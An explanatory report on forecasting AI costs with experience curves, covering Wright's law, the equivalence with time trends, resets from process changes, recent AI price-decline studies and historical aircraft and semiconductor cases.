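# Forecasting AI costs when a new method starts a new experience curve

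## What an experience curve is and why a new process can start a new one

An experience curve shows how a product's unit cost changes as its makers' cumulative output grows. For many products, the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles, so future costs can be estimated from the current cost and expected production. Aircraft engineers drew the first such curves, and economists and management consultants later found them in chemicals, semiconductors and many other industries. These estimates depend on manufacturers continuing to make the product in much the same way. When they change the method, the old curve can end and a new one can begin, with its own starting cost and rate of decline. Developers of artificial intelligence change their methods often, which makes it harder to forecast what AI will cost in a few years.

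### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft company Curtiss-Wright, published a study of how the quantity of airplanes built affects their cost. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of American bomber production in the Second World War, describes his graphs: cost, or one component of it, on the vertical axis, and the airplane's place in the production sequence on the horizontal. On ordinary axes the points fell steeply and then flattened out. On logarithmic axes they lay near a straight line, and a straight line on two logarithmic axes is a power law:

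C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

C(x) is the cost of the x-th unit, C₁ is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large x already is. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), which applies portfolio theory to technologies on experience curves, uses the term "progress ratio" for 2^(−b), the share of the cost that remains after a doubling, and "learning rate" for 1 − 2^(−b), the share that disappears. (Machine-learning engineers also use "learning rate" for a setting in their training software. It has nothing to do with cost.)

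If b = 0.322, then 2^(−0.322) is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. If the first airplane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the hundredth about 22,700. Each doubling of cumulative output reduces the hours per airplane by the same percentage, but takes more airplanes than the last. The first hundred airplanes contain more than six doublings and the next hundred contain one.

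*Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard's study of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, credits Wright's estimates with making 20% the accepted figure among engineers. But the figure varies with the type of work. *Profit from the Learning Curve*, a 1964 *Harvard Business Review* article, gives 20% for work that is three-quarters assembly and one-quarter machining, about 15% for an even split, and about 10% for work that is three-quarters machining. The article's explanation is that the learning comes mostly from people rather than machines. If that is right, there is reason to expect a new process that changes the mix of work to have a new slope.

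The original evidence was thin. Mishina points out that Wright's data stopped short of 150 airplanes in one case and 40 in the other, and that researchers favoured the power law because it was easy to calculate with and, later, because it fit well. Much larger data sets followed. At Boeing's main plant in Seattle, direct labour per B-17 bomber fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, and Mishina's simplest fit gives a learning rate of 27.9%. But monthly deliveries climbed from 5 airplanes to a peak of 362 over much the same period, so the savings may have come from running the plant at larger scale rather than from what workers and engineers learned. Cumulative output and the rate of output usually rise together, and Mishina doubts that statistics alone can separate their effects.

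Because the data can differ from the theory in this way, it helps to name them separately. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) uses "experience curve" for the plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law. On this usage, a curve that bends or jumps is still an experience curve, but it no longer follows Wright's law.

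### From labour hours to total cost

According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, the idea appeared in military procurement at least a decade before Wright's work, and Wright himself avoided calling his result a learning curve. Others used that name, which suited a measure that planners applied mainly to direct labour.

Labour is only part of what a buyer pays for. While labour per B-17 fell by almost 90%, the price the government paid Boeing fell by about 40%. The earliest B-17E cost $242,200 and the final B-17G cost $144,824. Mishina notes that materials dominated the total, and the later airplanes were also better.

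In 1966, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, applied the idea to total cost instead of labour. Its founder, Bruce Henderson, writes in *The Experience Curve* that the firm chose a new name to distinguish the behaviour of overall cost from the older learning curve. The decisive evidence came from semiconductors, where BCG compared prices with the industry's accumulated volume. In one group of products, prices after inflation fell steadily by about 25% with each doubling of that volume. In another, prices in current dollars stayed flat for long periods and then began a long, steep decline.

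In the second pattern, a sudden drop in price need not mean that anything has changed in the factory. BCG had data on prices, and a seller can keep a price high for years while costs fall. Henderson also claimed more for the curve than his evidence supported. He thought it so universal that its absence was almost a sign of mismanagement, so very little could count as evidence against it. In the same article, he conceded that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism.

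### Cost against time

A simpler way to forecast is to ignore production and extend the trend in time. Moore's law in its original form concerned computer chips, on which the number of transistors doubled about every two years. The generalised version says that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

C₀ is the initial cost and m is the rate of decline. The two laws appear to differ on what drives progress. Under Wright's law, costs fall because people learn by making things, so an idle factory brings no improvement, while under the generalised Moore's law costs fall as time passes.

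In practice the two are very hard to tell apart, for a reason that Devendra Sahal worked out in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production also grows exponentially, so that x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt). Solve this for time, which gives t = ln(x/x₀)/g, and put the result into the equation for cost:

C = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law, with b = m/g. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can work out the third.

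If cumulative production doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls by about 10.6% a year. Ten years contain five doublings, so Wright's law predicts a cost of 0.8⁵, or 33% of today's. The generalised Moore's law, which assumes a steady 10.6% annual fall, also predicts 33%. The two forecasts differ only if the growth of production changes. If cumulative production started to double every year, Wright's law would predict 11% of today's cost after a decade, and if it doubled only once in that decade, 80%. The generalised Moore's law would still predict 33% in both cases. BCG similarly told its clients that steady percentage growth in accumulated units lowers cost by the same percentage every year, and that the annual decline fades towards zero if production stops growing.

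Real industries mostly resemble the steady case. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one. They also found that each technology's measured Wright exponent was close to the value that Sahal's formula gives. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the identity to noisy data. If experience grows at a constant rate, the two laws give the same forecast and the same expected forecast error. Wright's law would have an advantage only if the growth of production varied widely.

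Lafond and colleagues consider the time trend just as good as Wright's law, and more convenient, for a forecast that assumes business as usual. Wright's law is worth the extra effort only for estimating how a change in production would affect cost, and only if experience causes the fall in cost. Neither equation has a term for a change of method.

### When the process changes

The important claim for AI is that each process has its own experience curve. When a better process makes an old one obsolete, progress along the old curve stops and costs follow a new curve. A process change with this effect is a reset.

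*Profit from the Learning Curve* reports that when an aircraft factory introduces a new model, "the curve essentially starts again", and labour per airplane returns to what the first unit of the old type required, provided the two types are similar. McNerney and colleagues say more generally that any mathematical description of a technology's cost is likely to fail once the technology changes substantially. Their best-known example is Ford's Model T, which became cheaper along a smooth curve until Ford replaced it with better, more expensive cars.

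A new curve can overtake an old one quickly because the count of units starts again. Suppose a manufacturer has made 1,000 units at a learning rate of 20%. It must make another 1,000 to cut its cost by a further 20%. Now a rival process appears with the same learning rate, and its first unit costs twice as much as a unit currently costs with the old process. By the eighth unit, after three doublings, the new process's cost has roughly halved, and from the ninth unit on it is cheaper than the old one. An observer who compared only the two costs at the start would have dismissed the new process.

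This arithmetic assumes that experience with the old process is worth nothing in the new one, which is too strict. Benkard found that some but not all of Lockheed's experience with one model of the L-1011 carried over to the next. A new process may therefore set a producer back only part of the way along the curve, and how far probably depends on how much of the old skill the new method still uses.

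Most of these examples involve a new product, whereas a process change is strictly a new way of making the same one. Some experience curves also continue unbroken through large changes of method. *Profit from the Learning Curve* draws a single line, with a learning rate of 20%, through the cost of oil-refining plants of 1942 and 1955, although by 1955 engineers could duplicate the original plant's capacity with a third of the steel. The line rests on two points, so it proves little, but it does show that whether a new method starts a new curve depends partly on how broadly one defines the product. The curve for a single design ends when that design is replaced, even though the curve for the whole industry may continue without a visible kink.

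### The AI terms

The AI systems are mostly language models, which are programs that use a large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict text. **Training** creates the model. The program guesses the next piece of a text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. **Inference** is using the finished model to produce answers. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every answer.

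A **token** is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Developers measure training data in tokens and commonly charge customers per million tokens.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The dollar cost depends on the price of the hardware and how fully the developer uses it.

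A model's **architecture** determines which numbers it combines and in what order. The **LSTM** (long short-term memory network), which dates from 1997, reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, so it must finish each step before starting the next. The **transformer**, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, relates the tokens of a passage directly to one another. During training it can process all of them at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel. The move from LSTMs to transformers is the standard example of a change of architecture.

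A **scaling law** is a fitted formula, usually a power law, for how a model's prediction error falls as its developer adds parameters, data or training compute. It looks much like Wright's law and is easy to confuse with it. However, a scaling law compares larger and smaller models built with the same recipe, whereas an experience curve describes how cost changes as an industry accumulates production. A scaling law would hold even if nobody learned to train models more cheaply.

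In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A **reasoning model** is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it answers. Each token of that working costs money to generate, so this way of training also changes the cost of inference.

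A new architecture, training method or way of running a model is a process change in the sense above, and any of them might start a new experience curve.

The first is whether a new process will arrive within the forecast period. Even a perfect fit to past costs does not settle this, because C₁ and b describe only the current process.

The second is when the reset will happen. In the Wright's-law example above, a forecaster who correctly predicts a reset that halves costs, but dates it three years too early, will underestimate costs by half for those three years.

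The third is how large the reset will be, which means both the new starting cost and the new slope. If cost halves once and the slope stays the same (a step), the old forecast is too high by a factor of two from then on. If the learning rate instead rises from 20% to 30%, the old forecast is too high by a factor of about two after five doublings of production and almost four after ten.

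## Choosing which AI cost to track and what counts as experience

Wright used the airplane as his unit and the number already built as his measure of experience. AI has no equally obvious unit. A developer trains a few models a year, no two alike, then runs them to produce tokens for customers who mostly want a question answered or a program repaired. Drawing an experience curve for AI therefore requires deciding which cost to track and what counts as experience, and those choices can determine whether costs appear to fall or rise.

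### Four costs to choose from

The closest equivalent to Wright's labour hours is the training compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed result. A researcher picks a target, such as a certain prediction error on a standard text, and works out how many operations each year's best recipe takes to reach it. Because the result is in FLOP, chip prices and profit margins don't affect it, so this is the best series for spotting a change of method. But it leaves out the cost of using the model, and developers trade training compute against that cost. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an analysis for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, points out that a model with 1 billion parameters could by then beat the 175-billion-parameter model of three years earlier, partly because developers now train small models on far more tokens than scaling laws once recommended. The extra training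 produces a model that is cheap to run, but a training-compute series shows only that the developer used more compute to reach the same result.

Most published trends instead follow the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) at a given date. In its simplest form, this is a price per token. The series is easy to build because price lists are public, but the analyst has to choose the benchmark and the pass mark, and the cheapest model above the mark may be good at that test and mediocre elsewhere. For example, in price data from the research organisation Epoch AI, Phi 4, a small model from December 2024, scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which OpenAI's larger GPT-4 Turbo scored 50%. Phi 4's price of $0.12 per million tokens therefore became the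 price of GPT-4 Turbo's level of performance on that benchmark. But Phi 4 scored below GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers side by side.

A price per token also doesn't account for differences in how many tokens models need. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, use more tokens than closed models on similar tasks. A price per completed task corrects for this by multiplying each model's prices by the number of tokens it uses. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a version called "expenditure at fixed score", which is the least one must spend on a model to reach a target score. It is finite only for models that can reach that score.

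The token counts matter most for agents, which are programs that call a model over many steps. Providers charge different rates for input (text the model reads) and output (text it writes), and many price studies blend the two at three parts input to one part output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examined coding runs in which, at low thinking effort, about 90% of the tokens were cached input, meaning text that the model had already processed and that the provider sells at a steep discount. Output made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. Based on those shares, a 3:1 blend would overstate the average price of a token about sixfold. This error would not affect the trend if it stayed constant, but a change in the provider's discount on cached text would change the real bill without changing the blended price.

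A buyer who always wants the best available model faces another trend. Appenzeller notes that OpenAI's o1, its leading model in late 2024, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. o1 also writes far more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. This series is useful to anyone budgeting for frontier models, but it is not an experience curve in Wright's sense, because the product keeps changing, much as Ford's did after the Model T.

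### What the price studies found

Appenzeller tracked the price of the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 qualified, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small open-weight model qualified at $0.06, a thousandfold drop, or tenfold per year. For a score of 83, the price fell 62-fold from March 2023, a similar pace. Appenzeller looked at models from only three developers, and his employer invests in AI companies, but later work with more data does not suggest that his estimate was too high for that period.

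In 2025 Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks. It kept each model that met the threshold at a lower price than any earlier model that did, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price against date. It left out reasoning models because they generate so many tokens that price per token is misleading. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the threshold, with a median of 50. When it used only data from January 2024 onward, the median rose to 200.

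These trends are fitted to very few points. The analysis contains only 36 distinct prices, and it fitted a trend to as few as four. For models matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the fitted trend is a 40-fold fall in price per year. The price fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.13 in May 2024, but only to $0.12 by that December. A forecaster who extended the trend from the end of 2024 would have predicted further steep falls when the price had, for the moment, almost stopped falling.

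Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The logit stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a given score. For models that no earlier model beat on both score and price, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on science questions and competition mathematics. The estimate for software repair was similar but rests on only 21 data points. Including all the models made the estimated fall smaller by almost a factor of two.

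The newest estimate of cost per task is in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, counting the tokens used. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In their most striking example, scoring 81% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That is a factor of more than 80 a year, much faster than their average. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the report's figures for the years before 2023 are extrapolations.

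Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a much smaller number by asking about the whole market. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, which he estimated from results on many benchmarks, and fitted

log(price) = α + β · capability + δₜ

The term δₜ is the month's price level with capability held constant. Its values form a "hedonic" index, the kind statistical agencies use for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026 the index fell about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that compared each model only with its own earlier price fell 7% a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

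Zhu also tried to measure a price per task but could not. One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year in logs from April 2025, another rises by 0.79 from September 2025, and another falls by 0.48 from March 2026. All the intervals include zero. The main weakness is that Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. The series includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so it doesn't contradict their 13-fold fall.

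*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models by price instead of capability. Prices per input token halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and showed almost no trend in the flagship tier. But Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls to $5 or less leaves the tier. This definition helps keep the flagship tier's measured price trend flat.

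| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model above an MMLU score, per token | 2021 to 2024 | 10× |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest non-reasoning model above a threshold, per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Emberson and Roodman, from Pplware | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 2023 to 2026 | 13× |
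| Zhu | All listed models, per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |
| Du | Models under $0.50, per input token | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9× |

### Why the numbers differ

Much of the spread probably comes from how new the chosen level of capability is. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, the first rate cuts the cost 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis set a new threshold each time a model beat the previous record, so each of its trends began when its level of capability was new and expensive.

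Zhu's data fit this too. The price of the cheapest models above the median capability of January 2025, a level many models had already passed, fell by only 0.46 a year in logs, or about 37%. For the top quarter, the price fell by 0.84, or 57%. These declines are still far smaller than 13-fold, and the shorter, later window may explain some of the remaining gap. In his central estimate, the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

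The number of tokens a model uses matters less than one might expect, at least for older models. Gundlach and colleagues give it as one reason their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's. But when Epoch AI compared its price trends with the full cost of running the benchmarks, the largest gap was between a 400-fold yearly fall per token and a 200-fold fall per evaluation. That comparison covers only models from before reasoning training, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for later ones.

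The hedonic method also values a gain in capability by how much more sellers charge for a better model than for a worse one in the same period. In Zhu's main estimate, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 75% more. If good models cost only moderately more than poor ones, a big improvement at an unchanged price counts as a moderate price cut. The threshold method instead compares what the first buyers of a capability paid with what the latest buyers pay. The hedonic result also depends on how far apart the models are on the capability scale. Zhu refitted the scale without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but under one treatment of measurement error the estimated yearly price decline fell from 0.89 to 0.38.

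As far as one can tell, all of these rates are correct, but they apply to different situations. Somebody who already uses a model and is waiting for the same quality to get cheaper should expect a rate closer to the slow ones. The fast rates apply to a capability that only the newest model has.

### Price is not cost

All of these series except training compute measure the prices buyers pay. An experience curve tracks production cost, and prices can diverge from costs for years, as BCG saw in semiconductors.

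Suppose a provider charges ten times its unit cost for a new capability. Over the next year, its cost halves and competition brings the price down to twice the new cost. The price has fallen tenfold and the cost twofold. A forecaster who extends the price trend for another year will predict another tenfold fall, which would put the price well below cost if cost only halves again. Markups can only shrink so far, so the price cannot keep falling faster than cost indefinitely. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman offer a vanishing scarcity premium as one possible explanation for the steep early falls, and Pplware notes that they did not test it.

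Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so they assume that competition keeps its price near cost. They divided the fall in hardware prices out of the decline in open-weight prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year that they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined. They attribute the faster decline in closed-model prices to shrinking margins. The method is sensible, but it would mislead if hosts of open-weight models have also been cutting their margins, or selling at a loss to win customers.

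Hardware alone explains roughly a sixth of a 13-fold fall, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips, so even the hardware contribution comes in jumps.

Outsiders seldom see unit costs directly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Calculating a cost per token would also require knowing how many tokens Anthropic served and how much of the computing went into research and training.

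### One release, several trends

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. Du gives its price as $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. If we treat the two models as equally capable, the price per token for that level of capability fell by 96% on the day of the release. If R1 and o1 also wrote answers of similar length, the price per task fell by about as much.

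For DeepSeek's own customers, however, the price per token of the company's best model rose by at least 15% when R1 overtook V3. V3 cost $0.48 per million tokens on Epoch AI's 3:1 blend. R1's input price alone was higher than that, and output costs more than input. R1 also wrote out long reasoning that V3 did not. If, for illustration, it used ten times as many tokens on a question, the question would have cost at least eleven times as much as before.

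R1's release had no direct effect on an index that follows each existing model's own price, because R1 had no earlier price to compare. Epoch AI's 2025 trends excluded R1 because it is a reasoning model. Prices in Zhu's index fell 14% in February 2025, when R1 entered his data, and he attributes about a third of that fall to R1.

Du concludes from R1's price that the high price of earlier reasoning models reflected market power, since no firm could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. That is possible, but DeepSeek may also have found a cheaper process or sold below cost, and we can't determine which from the price alone. The difference matters for forecasting because a cheaper process might start a new experience curve, while a lower margin reduces the price once without changing the underlying cost.

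### What counts as experience

Wright's measure of experience, the number of units produced, is hard to apply to software. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so copies can't serve as the units that become cheaper to make with experience. Training runs are closer to units of production, but each one makes a different product.

Serving tokens does look like manufacturing. A provider runs the same chips and the same model day after day, pays for electricity, and can learn to get more answers out of each machine. Cumulative tokens served would then be the natural measure of experience. There is no complete public count, however, and a token from a small model is hardly the same product as one from a large model. Zhu's results also suggest that this kind of learning isn't what drives prices. While a model stayed on sale, its list price barely moved, however many tokens its provider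 had served in the meantime. Prices for a given capability fell when new models arrived. (Providers might have cut their costs and kept the savings, so this is evidence about prices first of all.)

Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee make the general objection in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015). They examined 13 technologies that improved substantially in cost or performance before anyone produced them commercially, and traced the gains to deliberate research that introduced new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. If research can lower costs without any production, cumulative output is at best a stand-in for the real cause. The objection seems to me stronger in AI than in aircraft, because much of AI's improvement comes with new models developed in laboratories.

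One could count research effort instead, in researchers' hours or in the computing power spent on experiments. This is probably nearest to the cause, but developers publish little of it. Cumulative compute is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, and that training compute for frontier language models grows 5 times a year. Sahal's formula, b = m/g, then converts a price trend into a learning rate, if one assumes that the cumulative totals grow at the same pace:

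| Yearly fall in price | Learning rate, experience = chips sold | Learning rate, experience = training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (Zhu) | 32% | 20% |
| 13× (Emberson and Roodman) | 86% | 67% |
| 50× (Epoch AI, median) | 95% | 81% |

The same industry can have a learning rate of 20%, like Wright's airplanes, or 95%, which has no precedent in the earlier literature, depending on the choice of cost and experience measure. The figures are rough because the periods don't match exactly, but a rate of 86% per doubling is still hard to attribute to practice alone. It more likely also reflects research, falling margins and some changes of method, and there is no reason to expect all of these to continue in proportion to the number of chips sold.

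A crude check offers no support for using chips as the measure of experience. If experience with chips drove prices, the decline in prices should have slowed when growth in chip sales slowed. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, yet prices fell faster in Epoch AI's data to early 2025. This doesn't refute the idea, because competition and new models could have hidden the effect.

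A forecast does not need to identify the true cause of falling costs, which answers Funk and Magee's objection. Lafond and colleagues showed that a trend in time predicts costs as well as Wright's law does, as long as production grows steadily. For AI, using time also avoids an uncertain estimate of cumulative compute, so it is the better default. Cumulative compute is worth using when the question is about a change in supply, such as a shortage of chips or power, and then only with a wide range for the learning rate.

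For the vertical axis, the price per completed task at a fixed capability is closest to what a buyer wants to know, provided the token counts and prices date from the same time. The training compute needed to reach a fixed result should be tracked as well, because a cut in profit margins would lower the price without changing the compute.

Calendar time has one disadvantage when the method changes, because it does not restart as a count of units does. A forecaster who uses time and suspects a reset should therefore also record when the new method came into use and how much compute developers have used on it since.

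## Working out how a process change alters a cost curve

A forecaster needs to know how a new method affects costs as well as when it came into use. The method may lower costs once without changing the rate of learning, start the learning over again, or disrupt production for a few months with no lasting effect. Costs for the first few units can look alike in all three cases, but the forecasts for the hundredth unit can differ by a factor of three.

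### Four kinds of change

Cost analysts for the US government face this problem whenever a contractor moves from prototypes to regular production. The Government Accountability Office's guidance, *Two Theories Associated with Less Than Continuous Improvement*, describes two ways to handle it. In sequential theory, the unit count continues from the last prototype, and the curve shifts down by a fixed factor. In disjoint theory, the curve also shifts down, but the count restarts at one, so the rapid savings of the first few units happen again. Both theories assume that the learning rate stays the same.

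Suppose a product has a learning rate of 20% and its first unit costs 100. Unit 10 then costs 48, and unit 11 would cost 46 on the same process. After unit 10, the maker switches to a process that cuts the cost of unit 11 to 70% of that, or about 32, whether learning continues or restarts. If learning continues, unit 20 costs about 27. If it restarts, unit 20 is the tenth unit of a new series and costs about 15, because going from a first unit to a tenth takes more than three doublings of output, while going from unit 11 to unit 20 takes less than one.

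The slope can change too. GAO advises analysts to allow for this when past data strongly support it. For example, moving from an engineering workshop to a heavily automated line might both lower the curve and flatten it. If the learning rate in the example drops to 10% after the step, unit 20 costs about 30, and from about the ninetieth unit on, the old process would have been cheaper than the automated line.

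The fourth kind of change is temporary. According to *Profit from the Learning Curve*, labour per airplane often rose in the middle of a contract when the manufacturer altered the model, moved to another building or stopped work for a while, then fell quickly back towards the old line. Aircraft engineers called this rise and fall a "scallop". A scallop leaves the underlying curve where it was, unlike the restart that follows a wholly new airplane model.

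| What happens after unit 10 | Unit 11 | Unit 20 | Unit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.2 | 38.1 | 22.7 |
| Step to 70%, learning continues | 32.3 | 26.7 | 15.9 |
| Step to 70%, learning restarts | 32.3 | 15.4 | 7.6 |
| Step to 70%, learning rate falls to 10% | 32.3 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| New model, learning restarts from 100 | 100.0 | 47.7 | 23.5 |

A scallop would start somewhere above 46.2 and then fall back to the costs in the first row. While costs are still high, a scallop is hard to distinguish from a new model's restart.

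The effect of a restart in learning on forecast cost therefore depends largely on where the new series begins. The restart lowers the forecast in GAO's disjoint theory, because the new series begins at 32, but raises it for the new airplane, because that series begins at 100. A forecaster has to estimate both the new starting cost and how much of the old experience still counts.

A forecaster can also easily mistake a restart for a change of slope. If they plot the restarted series against total output without resetting the count, cost falls from 32.3 to 15.4 between units 11 and 20, which implies a learning rate of 58% per doubling. The same calculation gives 21% between units 100 and 200. The true rate is 20% throughout, but counting the ten old units inflates the estimate until they become a small share of the total. If the forecaster extends the 58% rate, the forecast will be far too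 low.

Repeated scallops can produce the opposite mistake. *Profit from the Learning Curve* describes an aircraft company whose costs were not falling as expected. The government had ordered many design changes, and the plant's engineers added their own improvements each time because production would be interrupted anyway. The general manager moved 15% of the design and tool engineers to another contract, then did so twice more. Extra changes dropped to about two and a half for each one the government required, and costs began to fall along the expected line. An analyst with only the early figures might have concluded that this airplane had a low learning rate.

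### When the new process starts out dearer

In the examples above, the maker has already decided to switch. Often the new process is dearer at first, and somebody has to keep using it until it improves. If its first unit costs k times as much as a unit from the old process, and the old cost stays flat, the number of doublings it needs to break even is

n = log(k) / log(1/(1 − L))

where L is the new process's learning rate. In the earlier example, where a process with a learning rate of 20% started at twice the old cost and became cheaper at its ninth unit, n is about 3.1. The answer depends heavily on L. At 30% the new process breaks even by the fourth unit, and at 10% not until the ninety-sixth. Nobody has good evidence about L when only two or three units exist.

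When a new process first matches the old unit cost, the extra money spent on its earlier units still has to be recovered. The first eight units cost more in total than eight made the old way, and the difference equals the cost of 2.7 old units. With a learning rate of 20%, savings on later units don't cover this difference until the twenty-fourth unit.

*Technological Shift* (Robinson, 1979) uses graphs to illustrate this problem. While the old technology dominates the market, it sets the price, so producers using the new one sell at a loss until their cost falls below that price. The losses are larger if established producers already sell close to cost, and smaller if their margins are high, which makes it easier for a rival to enter. Established producers can also prolong the losses by cutting prices. The graphs contain no industrial data, so they show what could happen but not how often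 it does.

An old process that is still improving is much harder to beat. Suppose the old process in the example has made only ten units, has the same learning rate, and keeps making one unit for every unit the new process makes. The new process then breaks even after about 62 units instead of nine. If the old process has made only eight units, the new one never catches up and stays about 2% more expensive, however many units both make. A mature process is much easier to beat because its cumulative output takes so long to double again.

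A process can therefore be in use for years before it affects the lowest cost on the market. When it does so depends partly on whether investors will pay for the early losses, which a forecaster can't learn from the old process's cost record. Robinson also describes a vicious circle in which high costs keep output low and low output prevents the learning that would reduce costs. A better process may fail this way even if a forecaster is right about its potential.

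### How much experience carries over

The Lockheed L-1011 is a good test of these categories because Lockheed recorded the labour hours for every airplane. The company built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. For the first 112, Benkard found that the ordinary curve fit closely, with a learning rate of 30%. Number 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose to a peak at number 181, whereas extending the 30% rate from number 112 gives about 177,000 hours for that airplane.

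The L-1011-500, a version with a shorter fuselage that went into production in 1978, explains only part of the rise in hours. Benkard estimates that about 70% of production tasks were common to the new version and the older ones, so introducing it partly restarted the learning. When he added a jump in hours at the date of the new version, the equation fitted better but missed the early part of the rise and its later peak. An equation in which experience decays fitted much better. He estimates that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year.

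This mattered so much because demand for airliners was erratic in the 1970s, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 airplanes a year. When Lockheed laid off workers it lost their skills, and under union seniority rules one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. The L-1011 program therefore had both a partial restart and a long loss of experience unrelated to any new process. A forecaster could not have predicted either from the hours for the first 112 airplanes, and figures for orders and employment would have been more useful.

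Microchip makers change their processes much more often. They make many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and the share that work is the yield. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing*, calculate the cost of a working chip as

c = W / (x · y)

where W is the cost of processing the wafer, x is the number of chips on it and y is the yield. A fifth less yield raises the cost of each working chip by a quarter.

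They used actual yields from eight processes for making 4-megabit DRAM, a type of memory chip, and assumed that every wafer cost $1,000. At a perfect yield, a chip would have cost about $15. One early process with poor yields cost almost $14 more per chip than the best of the eight at the time. Another started so badly that its extra cost per chip reached $1,466 in the second month, but this fell to $46 by the fifth and disappeared by the eleventh. Such recoveries were not typical. In the wider sample of factories, those that started with many defects struggled to close the gap, particularly on the most advanced processes.

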